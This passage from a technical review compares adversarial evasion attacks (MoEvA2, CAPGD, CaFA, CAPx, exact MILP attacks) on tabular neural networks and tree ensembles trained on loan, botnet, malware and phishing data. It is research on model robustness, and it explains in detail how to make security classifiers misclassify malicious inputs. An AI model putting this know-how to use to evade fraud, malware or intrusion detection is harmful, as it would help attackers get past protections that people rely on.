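|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 80.2% | 57.0% | 43.5% | 37.3% |
| Bank marketing | 47.5% | 26.7% | 8.8% | 12.6% |
| Income | 47.1% | 58.1% | 20.5% | 30.7% |

These rates are far below 97.48% and 100%, but several differences make the comparison uneven. The mined constraints are imperfect, since 5% to 15% of real test rows violate at least one, depending on the dataset. The tables also contain many categorical features (seven out of 13 in the income data), which small mutations are poorly suited to changing.

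The two teams probably also counted valid results differently. About 88% of the unaltered bank rows satisfy the mined constraints. If one surviving copy of the original row were enough for a valid result, as in the 2021 study, the share of valid results should be close to 88%, but it was 47.5%. This suggests that Ben-Tov and colleagues used a stricter test, judging only one altered row from each search.

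The bank result may be even weaker than it looks. The success formula in *CaFA* counts any valid row that the model misclassifies, including rows it misclassified before the attack. The MLP misclassifies 11% of ordinary bank rows. Unless the evaluation excluded these rows beforehand, an attack that changed nothing could have scored about as well as MoEvA2's 8.8%.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also ran MoEvA2 without the mined constraints, leaving only basic rules such as types and ranges. Its success rate on the MLPs fell only slightly, from 43.5% to 38.7% on phishing, from 8.8% to 8.4% on the bank data and from 20.5% to 18.4% on incomes. On the bank data, the search produced more valid rows without the mined constraints, 66.4% compared with 47.5%, though the model misclassified fewer of its rows. The third objective, which seemed valuable on loans and botnet traffic, therefore helped little here.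 One possible reason is that a single sum of 5,000 penalties gives the search little information about which columns to correct.

C-PGD's success rate on phishing was 3.4%, much lower than MoEvA2's, but its rates of 10.9% on the bank data and 25.4% on incomes were slightly higher. However, the researchers gave C-PGD a budget of 100 for the size of its changes, which in practice is no limit. MoEvA2's successful phishing examples changed two of the ten features on average, and the largest change to a numerical feature averaged a fifth of that feature's range. C-PGD's higher rates on the other two datasets don't show that it could match MoEvA2 with changes of a similar size.

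More recent work tests tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many tables. Given some labelled rows from a new table as context, they can classify other rows without further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) tested two, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and found that MoEvA2 became more effective the longer it ran, on a phishing dataset and a medical one. On the phishing data, going from 50 to 200 iterations more than halved the robust accuracy of both models. Extra iterations of CAPGD made little difference. A short MoEvA2 run would therefore have made these models look much more robust than they are.

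## Success rates against tree ensembles

MoEvA2 fools random forests much less often than it fools neural networks. It succeeded on 41.51% of the loans against a forest and 97.48% against a network trained on the same data. On the botnet rows, the rates were 5.41% and 100%. The lower rates matter because forests are common in practice. Simonetto and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a random forest was the most effective model on their botnet, malware and phishing data, and they note that financial firms value forests because they are easier to interpret.

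### Scores that change in steps

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, called a split threshold, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the tree's output. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees. Libraries such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost build boosted trees by training each tree to correct the errors of those before it, then adding up the outputs of all the trees.

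Suppose a forest for loans has only two trees. Tree 1 outputs 0.5 if the loan is at most 9,000, and 0.6 otherwise. Tree 2 outputs 0.3 if the applicant's income is above 42,000 and their other debts are at most 4,000, and 0.6 otherwise. The forest rejects anyone with an average of 0.5 or more. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and debts of 5,000 asks for 10,000:

| Change to the application | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Score |
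|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Loan of 9,500 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Loan of 9,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| Income of 43,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Debts of 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Income of 43,000 and debts of 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |

A tree ensemble's score is constant until a feature crosses a threshold, and then it jumps. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. A gradient attack such as PGD would compute a gradient of zero for almost any input and leave it unchanged.

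MoEvA2 can search without a gradient, but only if some candidates score better than others. If loans range from 0 to 40,000 and the mutation operator uses the common setting η = 20, only about 29% of mutations to the loan amount would lower it to 9,000 or less. The other 71% would leave g1 at 0.60. The leaf that gets the application accepted is harder to reach, because it requires two changes and neither improves the score by itself. The original dominates a candidate that only raises the income, so unless the population has room for dominated candidates, the search has to make both changes in the same child.

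Scores from real forests change in smaller steps. The loan forest in the 2021 experiments had 125 trees, so each tree could change the average by at most 0.008. Lowering a score from 0.56 to below 0.5 would require at least eight trees to reverse their output completely, or more trees to change partially. With so many trees, an income of 43,000 would probably cross a threshold in at least one and lower the score slightly. The search can build on these small decreases, although many mutations may still have no effect.

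*An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) shows the difficulty of changing one feature at a time. It compares two searches on boosted trees, one that moves a single feature past a threshold at each step and one that can move several features together to reach a new leaf. On images of handwritten digits, the first search stopped at an average L2 distance of 0.229 from the original and the second at 0.108. The gap was much smaller on HIGGS, a physics table with 28 features, where the distances were 0.011 and 0.009. MoEvA2 can change several features at once through crossover and mutation, so it should get stuck less often than the one-feature search, but nobody seems to have measured how often it does.

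### MoEvA2 on four random forests

Simonetto and colleagues tested forests on the loan and botnet data and on two other datasets, one of malware and one of phishing. The malware data describes 17,584 Windows programs, half of them malicious, with 24,222 features such as file sizes and the functions each program imports. The phishing data describes 11,430 web addresses, half of them fraudulent. The forests had an AUROC of 0.996 on the malware data and 0.968 on the phishing data.

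The researchers attacked the same numbers of loans and botnet rows as before, along with 1,308 malicious programs and 1,129 phishing addresses. They kept MoEvA2's settings from the neural network attacks and applied the loan settings (a budget of 0.2 and 100 generations) to the two new datasets.

The baseline is the Papernot attack, which Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow introduced in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016). This is the forest version that Ghamizi and colleagues had tried on the bank's model, without domain constraints. The table's columns mean the same as for the neural networks, and all figures are percentages of the original rows.

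| Dataset | Attack | C&M (success) | C (valid) | M (misclassified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | MoEvA2 | 41.51 | 99.98 | 61.84 |
| LCLD | Papernot | 0 | 0 | 11.86 |
| CTU-13 | MoEvA2 | 5.41 | 100 | 7.62 |
| CTU-13 | Papernot | 0 | 79.36 | 13.02 |
| Malware | MoEvA2 | 39.30 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | Papernot | 0 | 0 | 51.99 |
| Phishing | MoEvA2 | 31.89 | 100 | 32.06 |
| Phishing | Papernot | 8.50 | 84.23 | 11.25 |

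MoEvA2 did better than the Papernot attack on every dataset, but the reasons differed between datasets. On the phishing data, MoEvA2 fooled the forest on 362 addresses and found a valid adversarial example within the budget for 360 of them. The constraints were rarely an obstacle, and the main difficulty was changing the prediction. The Papernot attack fooled the forest on 127 addresses, and 96 of those results were also valid.

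On the loan data, MoEvA2 changed the tree ensemble's prediction for 61.84% of the applications, compared with 99.90% for the neural network. It found no valid adversarial example within the budget for about a third of the applications whose prediction it changed, compared with about 2% for the network.

The botnet forest was the hardest to fool, and MoEvA2 succeeded on only about 21 of the 389 rows. The Papernot attack changed the prediction for 13.02% of rows, compared with 7.62% for MoEvA2, but none of its altered rows was valid. This version of the Papernot attack can alter immutable features, which MoEvA2 must leave unchanged. Its higher rate shows that some botnet rows that look safe under MoEvA2's restrictions are vulnerable to an attacker with more freedom, but it doesn't prove that MoEvA2 missed anything within those restrictions.

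### The malware forest

MoEvA2 made the malware forest misclassify all 1,308 programs. It also found a valid altered row within the budget for every program, but for only 514 did it find one that was also misclassified.

The plateaus can't explain the other 794 failures, because the search got the score past the threshold each time. One possible cause is the relations between features. The malware data has only seven such relations, four of them linear. One is that the number of imported functions marked as present can't exceed the recorded total. If a program has a recorded total of 120 and 118 functions marked as present, an attack that marks five more exceeds the total by 3. Raising the total to 123 would repair the row, if the attacker can change that feature.

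The perturbation budget is another possible cause, and may be the more important. Simonetto and colleagues include the budget in their definition of C but don't mention it in their definition of M, so some of the misclassified rows may have been too far from the original. Because a budget of 0.2 rules out any change to a yes/no column, the attack must have changed only quantities such as sizes and counts in all 514 successful rows.

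This makes the 39.30% hard to interpret as a measure of danger. Adding an unused import is a natural way to disguise a program, but the budget rules it out. A looser budget might raise the success rate considerably. The paper doesn't report how many of the misclassified rows broke a relation and how many exceeded the budget, which would separate the two causes.

### Why the forests resisted more than the networks

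Only the loan and botnet data allow a comparison between model types, because the study has no neural networks for malware or phishing. Differences in model performance or attack settings don't explain the gap in success rates. The two loan models were about equally accurate, the botnet forest's AUROC of 0.993 nearly matched the network's, and MoEvA2 had the same settings in each pair. Simonetto and colleagues note the low success rate on the botnet forest but don't test any explanation for it. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude in their review that researchers still don't understand well what makes gradient-free attacks effective under realistic tabular constraints.

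The search may waste too many mutations on plateaus and run out of time. A longer search made a large difference for the botnet network, but the study reports no such comparison for the forests, so it isn't clear whether 5.41% is close to the maximum or would keep rising. Running the attack on the forests for 10,000 generations would help answer this, as would counting the mutations that leave g1 unchanged.

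Another conjecture is that the forests really are more robust, meaning that fewer valid adversarial examples exist within the budget. Evidence from other datasets points the other way. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) computed the smallest change needed to fool several models that recognise handwritten digits. Smaller changes were enough to fool boosted trees and random forests than the other models, which included a three-layer neural network, logistic regression and a support vector machine.

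Zhang and colleagues found similar weaknesses in forests trained on tables. Their forest for HIGGS was only 70% accurate, a modest predictor like the loan model. On average, an L2 change of 0.009 was enough to fool it, less than a twentieth of the distance allowed for the loans. For a forest that predicts the type of tree cover on a piece of land, the average was 0.055. If the loan forest is similar, MoEvA2 probably missed many adversarial examples.

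However, neither study limited which features an attacker could change or required the altered rows to satisfy relations between features. In both the loan and the botnet data, about two-fifths of the features are immutable. The forests may rely on these features more than the networks do. Researchers could test this conjecture by comparing how much each model's predictions depend on them.

A forest may also spread its decision over more features than a network does, so that a small change to a few columns flips too few trees to change the prediction. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) tuned its tree models partly to encourage reliance on a diverse set of features, to make them more robust. But the digit results show that even ensembles of hundreds of trees can be fragile, so diversity alone seems unlikely to account for the difference.

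On the loan data, the attack's failures seem at least as likely to come from the limits of the search as from the strength of the forest. The botnet data is harder to judge because it has many more relations and immutable features. An attack that always finds an adversarial example when one exists would settle the question for both datasets.

### Exact attacks

Kantchelian and colleagues designed an attack of this kind. It rewrites the forest as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then finds the closest row that the model misclassifies, or proves that there is none. The program has four main parts:

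- A variable for each question in the trees, which is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. The answers must be consistent: a loan of at most 9,000 is also at most 9,500.
- A variable for each leaf. Exactly one leaf in each tree is active, and the answers on the path to it must match.
- An inequality that requires the active leaves to add up to a different prediction.
- An objective, which is the distance from the original row.

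For the two-tree forest above, the solver would raise the income to just over 42,000, lower the debts to 4,000 and leave the loan at 10,000. It wouldn't reduce the loan because that change alone isn't enough to get the application accepted and isn't needed once the other two are made. Unlike MoEvA2, the solver doesn't depend on intermediate rewards, so plateaus don't misdirect its search.

However, the problem can take extremely long to solve. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a set of trees. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is a statement such as "A or not B or C". Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and a large negative number if it is false. The total is positive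 only if every clause is true, so a method that could always find a positive total quickly could also solve every such puzzle quickly.

In practice, forests are often much easier than this worst case. Zhang and colleagues timed the exact attack on random forests of up to 1,000 trees, using nine datasets. The average time per row ranged from 0.008 to 30 seconds for L2 distance. Boosted trees took longer, and the average for HIGGS was 52 minutes per row when the attack minimised the largest change to any feature.

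These times make it puzzling that Ghamizi and colleagues got no valid adversarial example in 20 hours when they tried Kantchelian's attack on HELOC, a public credit dataset. They blame the poor scalability of SAT solvers, which work with logical formulas, whereas Kantchelian and colleagues used mixed-integer programming. The result may therefore reflect the limits of a particular solver or translation of the constraints more than those of exact attacks in general. Ghamizi and colleagues call the trial exploratory and don't give the size of the forest or the number of rows.

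Non-linear constraints are a more basic obstacle, because a linear program can't express them directly. Some become linear once the immutable features have fixed values. For example, if the interest rate is fixed at 1% a month, the instalment is 0.033214 times the loan amount for a 36-month term and 0.022244 times the loan amount for a 60-month term. Both equations are linear, and a yes/no variable can represent the choice of term. An exact attack on the loan forest may therefore be practical if the other non-linear relations simplify in the same way. Simonetto and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison, so it isn't known how many of the 58.49% of loans that survived MoEvA2 would also survive an exact attack.

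### Searching over leaves

Zhang and colleagues proposed a faster attack that gives up the guarantee. It relies on the fact that a row's prediction depends only on which leaf it reaches in each tree. All the rows that reach the same combination of leaves form a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The attack searches through these boxes:

1. Generate 20 random rows that the model misclassifies, and move each one towards the original as far as possible without losing the misclassification.
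2. Find the combination of leaves that the row reaches.
3. List the combinations that differ in one tree and are closer to the original.
4. Move to the closest one that the model still misclassifies, and repeat until there is none.

Suppose the attack on the two-tree forest starts from a loan of 6,000, an income of 60,000 and debts of 1,000, for which the trees output 0.5 and 0.3. The closest row with the same outputs has a loan of 9,000, an income just over 42,000 and debts of 4,000. Switching tree 1 to its other leaf allows the loan to return to 10,000, and the score of 0.45 is still low enough. The attack then stops because no further switch keeps the application accepted, and in this case it has found the best possible answer.

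On the nine random forests, the average L2 distance was at most 7% above the exact minimum, and the attack took less than a tenth of a second per row. For the tree-cover forest, it matched the exact result to three decimal places in 0.04 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for the exact method. It was less precise on boosted trees, where the largest change to a feature averaged up to 2.15 times the minimum.

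The attack requires access to every tree, so it wouldn't suit an attacker who sees only scores. It also doesn't account for domain constraints. Zhang and colleagues call a combination of leaves valid if any row can reach it, even a row that could never occur in real data. For example, the box of rows that reach a combination might contain only loans of at most 9,000 with an instalment above 310, which is too high for any such loan at 1% a month over 36 months. A constrained version would have to search each box for a row that satisfies the relations between features, instead of adjusting each feature separately.

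If the attacker knows the split thresholds, MoEvA2's mutation operator could move a feature just past the next threshold instead of choosing a random value. This would avoid mutations too small to affect any tree, and the constraint penalties would work as before. It wouldn't help the search reach leaves that require several changes at once.

### Boosted trees

The most recent results on a boosted model come from Silva and colleagues' study of CatBoost. They trained the model on only four features of network connections, two numerical (bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical (protocol and connection state). Its accuracy was 99.74%. Besides HopSkipJump, they ran three other attacks that don't need gradients. They then repaired the results by rounding values that must be whole numbers and choosing one value for each categorical feature. Only A2PM needed no repair,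 because it changes values according to patterns that the user specifies for each column.

| Attack | Predictions changed, no repair | Predictions changed, repaired | Time for 1,000 rows, with any repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2PM | 89.2% | not needed | 0.17 s |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% | 196 s |
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% | 422 s |
| ZOO | 0% | 0% | 2.2 s |

ZOO probably failed because of the plateaus. It estimates the gradient by comparing the model's scores for slightly different inputs, and a tree model usually gives such inputs the same score. The reported distance between the rows it produced and the originals was zero, as one would expect if it found no direction to move in.

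The repair step hurt the Boundary Attack most. This attack looks for rows just past the point where the prediction changes, so rounding a value or resetting a category can easily move a row back across it. The same problem affected PGD with a solver in the neural-network experiments. A2PM avoids it by respecting the column types from the start, which suggests that even simple constraints work better when applied during an attack than afterward.

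A2PM's 89.2% success rate isn't directly comparable with MoEvA2's 5.41% on the botnet forest. A2PM's median distance was about 2, which is roughly what switching one category adds on the scale that Silva and colleagues use. Switching a category such as the protocol may produce a different kind of connection. A2PM also didn't have to satisfy any relations between features.

Silva and colleagues didn't include MoEvA2, and no published experiment appears to run it directly against XGBoost, LightGBM or CatBoost. The five architectures that Simonetto and colleagues attacked in 2024 were all neural networks. Trying adversarial examples made for another model on boosted trees would test whether the examples transfer, not how well the search works against the trees themselves.

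MoEvA2 could be tested directly on boosted trees, since it works with any classifier that returns probabilities. Boosted trees might even be easier targets than random forests. Zhang and colleagues ran exact attacks without domain constraints, and on seven of the nine datasets, the smallest change that fooled the model was smaller on average for the boosted trees than for the forest. This comparison is rough because the ensembles differed in size and the attacks used different samples of rows, but it is a reason not to assume that the forests' resistance to MoEvA2 extends to boosted trees.

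## When search beats gradient attacks, and when it does not

Gradient attacks are of little use against tree ensembles, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. Against a neural network an attacker can use either method, so the case for search needs more support there. It usually rests on four claims:

- A gradient attack needs a differentiable model and differentiable constraints, whereas search only needs numbers to compare.
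- When a table has many constraints, their gradients pull a row in conflicting directions.
- A gradient step moves each feature separately, so it breaks equations that link features.
- A population explores many regions at once, whereas a gradient attack follows one path and can get stuck.

The first MoEvA2 experiments seemed to support these claims, but the gradient attack they used, C-PGD, was weak. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues designed a stronger gradient attack, CAPGD, and compared it with MoEvA2 on 20 neural networks.

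### How CAPGD works

CAPGD (Constrained Adaptive Projected Gradient Descent) maximises the same quantity as C-PGD, the model's loss minus the constraint penalties. It runs once from the original row and once from a random point within the perturbation budget ε. The random start reduces the risk that the attack gets stuck early among invalid rows.

The step size begins at 2ε, so the first move can cross the whole permitted region. At set checkpoints, CAPGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

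- The loss minus penalties rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The best value has not improved since the last checkpoint, and CAPGD did not halve the step there.

In a ten-iteration run, the length used in 2024, the checkpoints come at iterations 3 and 5 and at every iteration after that. The steps in C-PGD's fixed schedule add up to only about 11% of ε over ten iterations.

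CAPGD also uses momentum, so each move combines 75% of the newly computed step with 25% of the previous move. If the previous move cut a loan by 400 and the new step would raise it by 200, CAPGD raises it by 50.

CAPGD repairs equations after every step. If a constraint sets a single feature equal to a formula, the repair computes the formula and writes the result into that column. For example, when a step cuts the loan from 10,000 to 9,500, the repair changes the instalment to 315.54. The repair also enforces bounds, types and immutability, but CAPGD still relies on the penalties to satisfy inequalities between features.

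Simonetto and colleagues removed some of these parts one at a time. The table shows the results for TabNet, one of their five network designs, on phishing addresses, loans and WiDS, a dataset that describes 91,713 intensive-care patients and records whether they survived. The figures are robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Version of CAPGD | Phishing | Loans | Intensive care |
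|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 19.3 | 6.3 | 10.2 |
| No repair after each step | 19.2 | 30.4 | 10.1 |
| Random start only | 27.6 | 33.1 | 20.7 |
| Original start only | 29.7 | 10.8 | 17.5 |
| No adaptive step | 34.4 | 7.3 | 42.3 |

Each part tested matters on only some datasets. The repair helped only on the loan data, and the adaptive step made the largest difference on the intensive-care data. The study did not include a version without momentum, so momentum's contribution is unknown.

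CAPGD may also discard successes, meaning valid rows that the model misclassifies. According to the published pseudocode, it returns the row with the highest loss minus penalties, even if that row is invalid. Suppose it finds a success with a loss of 0.9 and no penalty, then an invalid row with a loss of 1.5 and a penalty of 0.2. It returns the invalid row, because 1.5 minus 0.2 is 1.3, which is higher than 0.9. Storing every success would avoid this, as it would in MoEvA2.

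Even so, CAPGD was far stronger than earlier gradient attacks. It succeeded on every row where C-PGD or LowProFool did, and on 6,597 others, counting a row once for each model it fooled. LowProFool is an older attack that ignores relations between features.

### Twenty neural networks

The comparison covers four datasets and five architectures. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention, which weighs features according to the rest of the row. RLN learns a separate regularisation strength for each weight, STG learns gates that switch features off, and VIME is pretrained to fill in hidden values. Simonetto and colleagues attacked only rows of the class an attacker would want to escape, such as botnet traffic, and set ε to 0.5 throughout.

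Each cell gives the robust accuracy after CAPGD, then after MoEvA2. "Noise" marks differences that fall within the 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Phishing | Loans (LCLD) | Botnet (CTU-13) | Intensive care (WiDS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 10.9 / 18.2 | 27.1 / 10.7 | 95.3 / 95.3 | 48.0 / 59.2 |
| RLN | 12.6 / 23.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 97.8 / 94.0 | 61.8 / 67.7 |
| VIME | 56.3 / 56.5 (noise) | 2.6 / 24.1 | 95.1 / 40.8 | 51.4 / 59.4 |
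| STG | 72.6 / 58.2 | 55.5 / 55.4 (noise) | 95.3 / 95.3 | 65.1 / 68.8 |
| TabNet | 19.3 / 17.5 | 6.3 / 0.8 | 96.1 / 0.0 | 10.2 / 13.9 |

CAPGD did better on ten models and MoEvA2 on eight, with two exact ties. If the two differences within the noise also count as ties, CAPGD leads nine to seven, with four ties. CAPGD did better on all five intensive-care models. On CTU-13, CAPGD didn't lower any model's accuracy, whereas MoEvA2 reduced TabNet's from 96.1% to zero.

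Averaged over all 20 models, robust accuracy was 43.0% after MoEvA2 and 49.0% after CAPGD. Without CTU-13, CAPGD was the stronger attack, with robust accuracy of 33.3% compared with 35.7% for MoEvA2. The paper's claim that MoEvA2 did best "across all datasets" is true of the average but not of each dataset. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* similarly describes MoEvA2 as slower but more effective, though on this evidence that advantage depends on one of the four datasets.

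The two attacks also succeeded on partly different rows. Simonetto and colleagues counted the rows successfully attacked by CAPGD, MoEvA2 and BF*, an older search method that doesn't handle relations between features. CAPGD alone succeeded on 477 rows, and MoEvA2 alone on 953. Leaving out BF*, the counts in their diagram add up to 480 rows where only CAPGD succeeded, 1,310 where only MoEvA2 did, and about 6,250 where both did. These counts combine five runs of each attack, which helps MoEvA2 more because its results vary more between runs.

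### Do the constraints have to be differentiable?

All 20 models have gradients, so this comparison can't show search's advantage on trees. It does show that the constraints are less of an obstacle than one would expect from the argument. The penalties consist mostly of arithmetic, absolute values, maxima and minima, which have a usable slope except at a few points. Most of the relations in the loan data are non-linear, yet CAPGD cut the RLN model's accuracy to 0.2%. Half of the 14 relations in the phishing data are "if … then" rules, and CAPGD still cut RLN's accuracy there from 94.4% to 12.6%.

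The claim would matter more if validity depended on a program that returned only "valid" or "invalid", such as the checker behind an online form. This output provides no useful gradient, so CAPGD couldn't use it. MoEvA2 could still use it as a penalty of 0 or 1, though this would be less informative than a graded penalty.

### Many constraints at once

CTU-13 has far more constraints than the other datasets, but it also has the most features, 756 compared with 186 for the next largest. Either could explain why CAPGD failed. Simonetto and colleagues separated the two by attacking the same trained models again while enforcing only some of the 360 constraints:

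- Two equations, one for packets sent and one for packets received, each require two sums to match. Each involves 90 features.
- 34 limits state that the average packet can hold at most 1,500 bytes.
- 324 ordering rules compare statistics for the same port. For example, a minimum can't exceed a maximum.

| Constraints enforced | CAPGD on VIME | CAPGD on TabNet | CAPGD, then MoEvA2, on VIME |
|---|---|---|---|
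| All 360 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 40.8 |
| 34 packet-size limits | 0.0 | 31.4 | 0.0 |
| 10% of the ordering rules | 11.3 | 43.0 | 0.6 |
| 25% of the ordering rules | 37.8 | 59.9 | 2.5 |
| 50% of the ordering rules | 93.2 | 84.5 | 8.3 |
| All 324 ordering rules | 95.1 | 95.3 | 19.0 |
| Equation for packets sent | 95.1 | 96.1 | 2.8 |
| Equation for packets received | 95.1 | 96.1 | 1.9 |

With only the packet-size limits, CAPGD fooled VIME on every row. The model and its 756 features were unchanged, so the constraints, not the number of features, must have stopped the earlier attack. As the number of ordering rules grew, CAPGD became steadily weaker on both models. MoEvA2 also did worse against VIME, but still much better than CAPGD.

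These results are the best evidence for the claim about many constraints, but they don't prove that the constraints' gradients conflict. The explanation may be simpler, because a gradient step usually moves most of the mutable features a little and so can break many rules at once. For example, if a port carried no traffic, its minimum and maximum are both zero, and a step that raises the minimum more than the maximum breaks the rule that the minimum can't exceed the maximum. If 20 rules started with such ties and each independently had an even chance of holding after a step, all 20 would hold only about once in a million steps. The penalties would then pull the features back, but the next step could break other rules.

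A mutation in MoEvA2 may change only a few features, which would leave most of the ties unaffected. If so, search does well on CTU-13 because its changes are sparse, not because it resolves conflicts between constraints. An easy check would be to count how many features were changed in the successful examples.

### Equations that a repair can and cannot fix

A single equation was enough to stop CAPGD on all five CTU-13 models. Constraints cannot conflict when there is only one, so this result supports the separate claim that gradient steps break equalities.

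The loan results show that a repair can solve this problem. The instalment stands alone on one side of its equation, so CAPGD can always compute the right value. Removing the repair weakened the attack on all five loan models by about 4 to 24 percentage points.

The CTU-13 equations have a sum on each side. The published repair algorithm would skip them because it acts only when the left-hand side is a single feature. An attacker could rewrite each equation so that one packet count equals a combination of the other 89 features. The repair would then work as long as that count is mutable and the result stays within its bounds. The paper doesn't report trying this, so CAPGD's failure may come partly from how the researchers wrote the equations.

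MoEvA2 can satisfy an equation with 90 features without having to solve it. The original row already satisfies the equation, and at least 342 of the 432 mutable features play no part in it, so a search that changes only those features keeps the equation true. Random changes to the features in the equation would almost never make its two sums match. The same approach works for loans, where an attacker can change the income without changing the loan or its instalment.

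Gradient attacks can be selective too. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe FENCE, which finds the feature with the largest gradient and then updates it together with the features that depend on it. FENCE's designers also prepared the version of CTU-13 used in these experiments, but the 2024 comparison doesn't include their attack. The zero successes on CTU-13 therefore apply only to CAPGD, C-PGD and LowProFool, and don't show that every gradient attack would fail there.

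### One path or a whole population

The intensive-care results are the clearest evidence that MoEvA2's wide exploration is not a general advantage. The data has 186 features but only 30 relations, all linear. One gradient calculation gives a useful direction for every feature, whereas a genetic algorithm has to find useful changes by trial and error. With so few relations to break, changing many features at once carries little risk of making an example invalid.

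CAPGD also gets some of the benefit of exploration by starting a second time from a random point. On the intensive-care data, TabNet's robust accuracy was 17.5% when CAPGD started only from the original row, and adding the random start lowered it to 10.2%. More starts might lower it further, with little computation compared with evolving a whole population.

Exploration seems to help against some models. On the phishing data, MoEvA2 left the STG model with a robust accuracy of 58.2%, compared with 72.6% for CAPGD. On the loan data, it reduced TabTransformer's robust accuracy by about 16 points more than CAPGD did. The constraints can't fully explain these gaps, because CAPGD did better than MoEvA2 against other models on the same datasets.

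### Hidden gradients and unequal effort

The architecture itself may have made the gradient attack less effective. Some models have gradients that are tiny or point in unhelpful directions even though adversarial examples exist nearby, a problem known as gradient masking. These models can appear robust to CAPGD when they are not robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* cites a recommendation by Athalye and colleagues to guard against this by also running attacks that don't use gradients. MoEvA2's lead against STG on the phishing data is a warning sign of gradient masking.

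Masking can't be the main reason for the CTU-13 results on VIME and TabNet, because CAPGD fooled both models when it had fewer constraints to satisfy. STG is harder to interpret because its robust accuracy on CTU-13 stayed at 95.3% for both attacks, whichever constraints applied. Perhaps its gates switched off every feature that an attacker can change, in which case no valid attack could succeed. It would be worth inspecting the gates before calling the model robust.

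The attacks also used very different amounts of computation. For each row, MoEvA2 created 10,000 candidates, while CAPGD took ten steps from each of two starting points. When Simonetto and colleagues ran the two attacks in sequence, giving CAPGD ten times as many iterations changed none of the CTU-13 results, so taking fewer steps doesn't explain why it did worse there. Making the search ten times as long lowered the robust accuracy of RLN and VIME on CTU-13 to almost zero. On the intensive-care data, extending either attack lowered robust accuracy by less than five points, so CAPGD's lead there doesn't come from stopping the search too early.

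### CaFA: find a change, then repair it

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that 13 of the 19 gradient attacks in their review were adaptations of image attacks, and suggested that small changes to existing attacks may often be enough. Three attacks published in 2025 go further by changing how gradient attacks handle constraints.

*CaFA* separates fooling the model from satisfying the relations. It begins by mining the training data for denial constraints, which are combinations of conditions that can't occur together. For example, a web page can't have 100% empty links and also 20% external links. The attack itself then has two stages:

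1. A version of PGD called TabPGD scales each step to the range of the feature, rounds whole numbers and changes categories. For a categorical feature, it adds up the gradients over several steps and chooses the category with the largest total. An optional extension repeats the attack and freezes the least useful feature each time, so that the final change involves fewer columns.
2. A logic solver looks for a nearby row that satisfies the mined constraints. It may change only some of the features, and CaFA uses a binary search to keep their number small.

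The 2021 experiments also combined PGD with a solver, but that attack never succeeded. CaFA's solver has less to repair because TabPGD breaks fewer relations. The CaFA researchers suggest this is because their rows stay closer to the original, which already satisfies the constraints. Small, sparse changes may therefore help a gradient attack for the same reason they may help MoEvA2.

The CaFA paper tests its attack on the same three datasets as MoEvA2 and reports that it found valid adversarial examples more often than earlier attacks. However, CaFA could move each numerical feature by at most a thirtieth of its range, a limit that didn't apply to categories, while MoEvA2 minimises a distance in which switching a category counts as a large change. CaFA's advantage may therefore come partly from its freedom to switch categories.

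The comparison also provides little evidence about constraints that are equations. To keep the mining fast, the researchers allowed each condition to compare values of only one feature at a time. These conditions can rule out some impossible combinations, but they can't require an instalment to equal the result of a formula, so CaFA's success doesn't show that its method would work on LCLD or CTU-13.

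Another result challenges the idea that constraints protect a model. Earlier work reported attack success rates of at most 60.0% under a different set of mined rules and argued that such rules make models more robust. TabPGD reached 87.6% under the same kind of rules, so the earlier low rates came from a weak attack.

### CAPx: constraints with their own weights

C-PGD and CAPGD add up all the constraint penalties without weights. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) tries to balance the constraints by giving each one two weights that change during the attack. The method has two versions, whose names differ only in the case of the last letter. CAPX looks for one change that fools the model on many rows, and CAPx attacks a single row.

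For a constraint gⱼ(x) ≤ bⱼ, the method keeps a multiplier λⱼ and a penalty weight ρⱼ. It computes

ζⱼ = max(gⱼ(x + δ) − bⱼ, −λⱼ/ρⱼ)

and then adds λⱼζⱼ + ½ρⱼζⱼ² to the function that it minimises. That function also contains ½‖δ‖², to keep the change small, and similar terms for fooling the model. Each iteration moves δ down the gradient and then updates λⱼ to λⱼ + ρⱼζⱼ.

Suppose packets can hold at most 1,500 bytes, the altered row has 1,502, λ is 0.5 and ρ is 1. Then ζ is 2 and λ rises to 2.5, which gives the constraint more weight in the next iteration. If the row then drops to 1,490 bytes, ζ is −2.5 and λ returns to zero. In general, λ grows while the row violates the constraint and shrinks when the row satisfies it with room to spare. This is an augmented Lagrangian method.

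Nishad and colleagues compared CAPx with MoEvA2 at a distance budget of 0.4. They used LCLD, general network traffic, network traffic from medical devices, and sensor readings from a water-treatment plant and a water-distribution system. In the shorter test, CAPx ran for 300 iterations and MoEvA2 created 9,600 candidates per row, close to the 10,000 it had in the 2024 comparison. In the longer test, CAPx ran for 625 iterations and MoEvA2 created 200,000 candidates per row.

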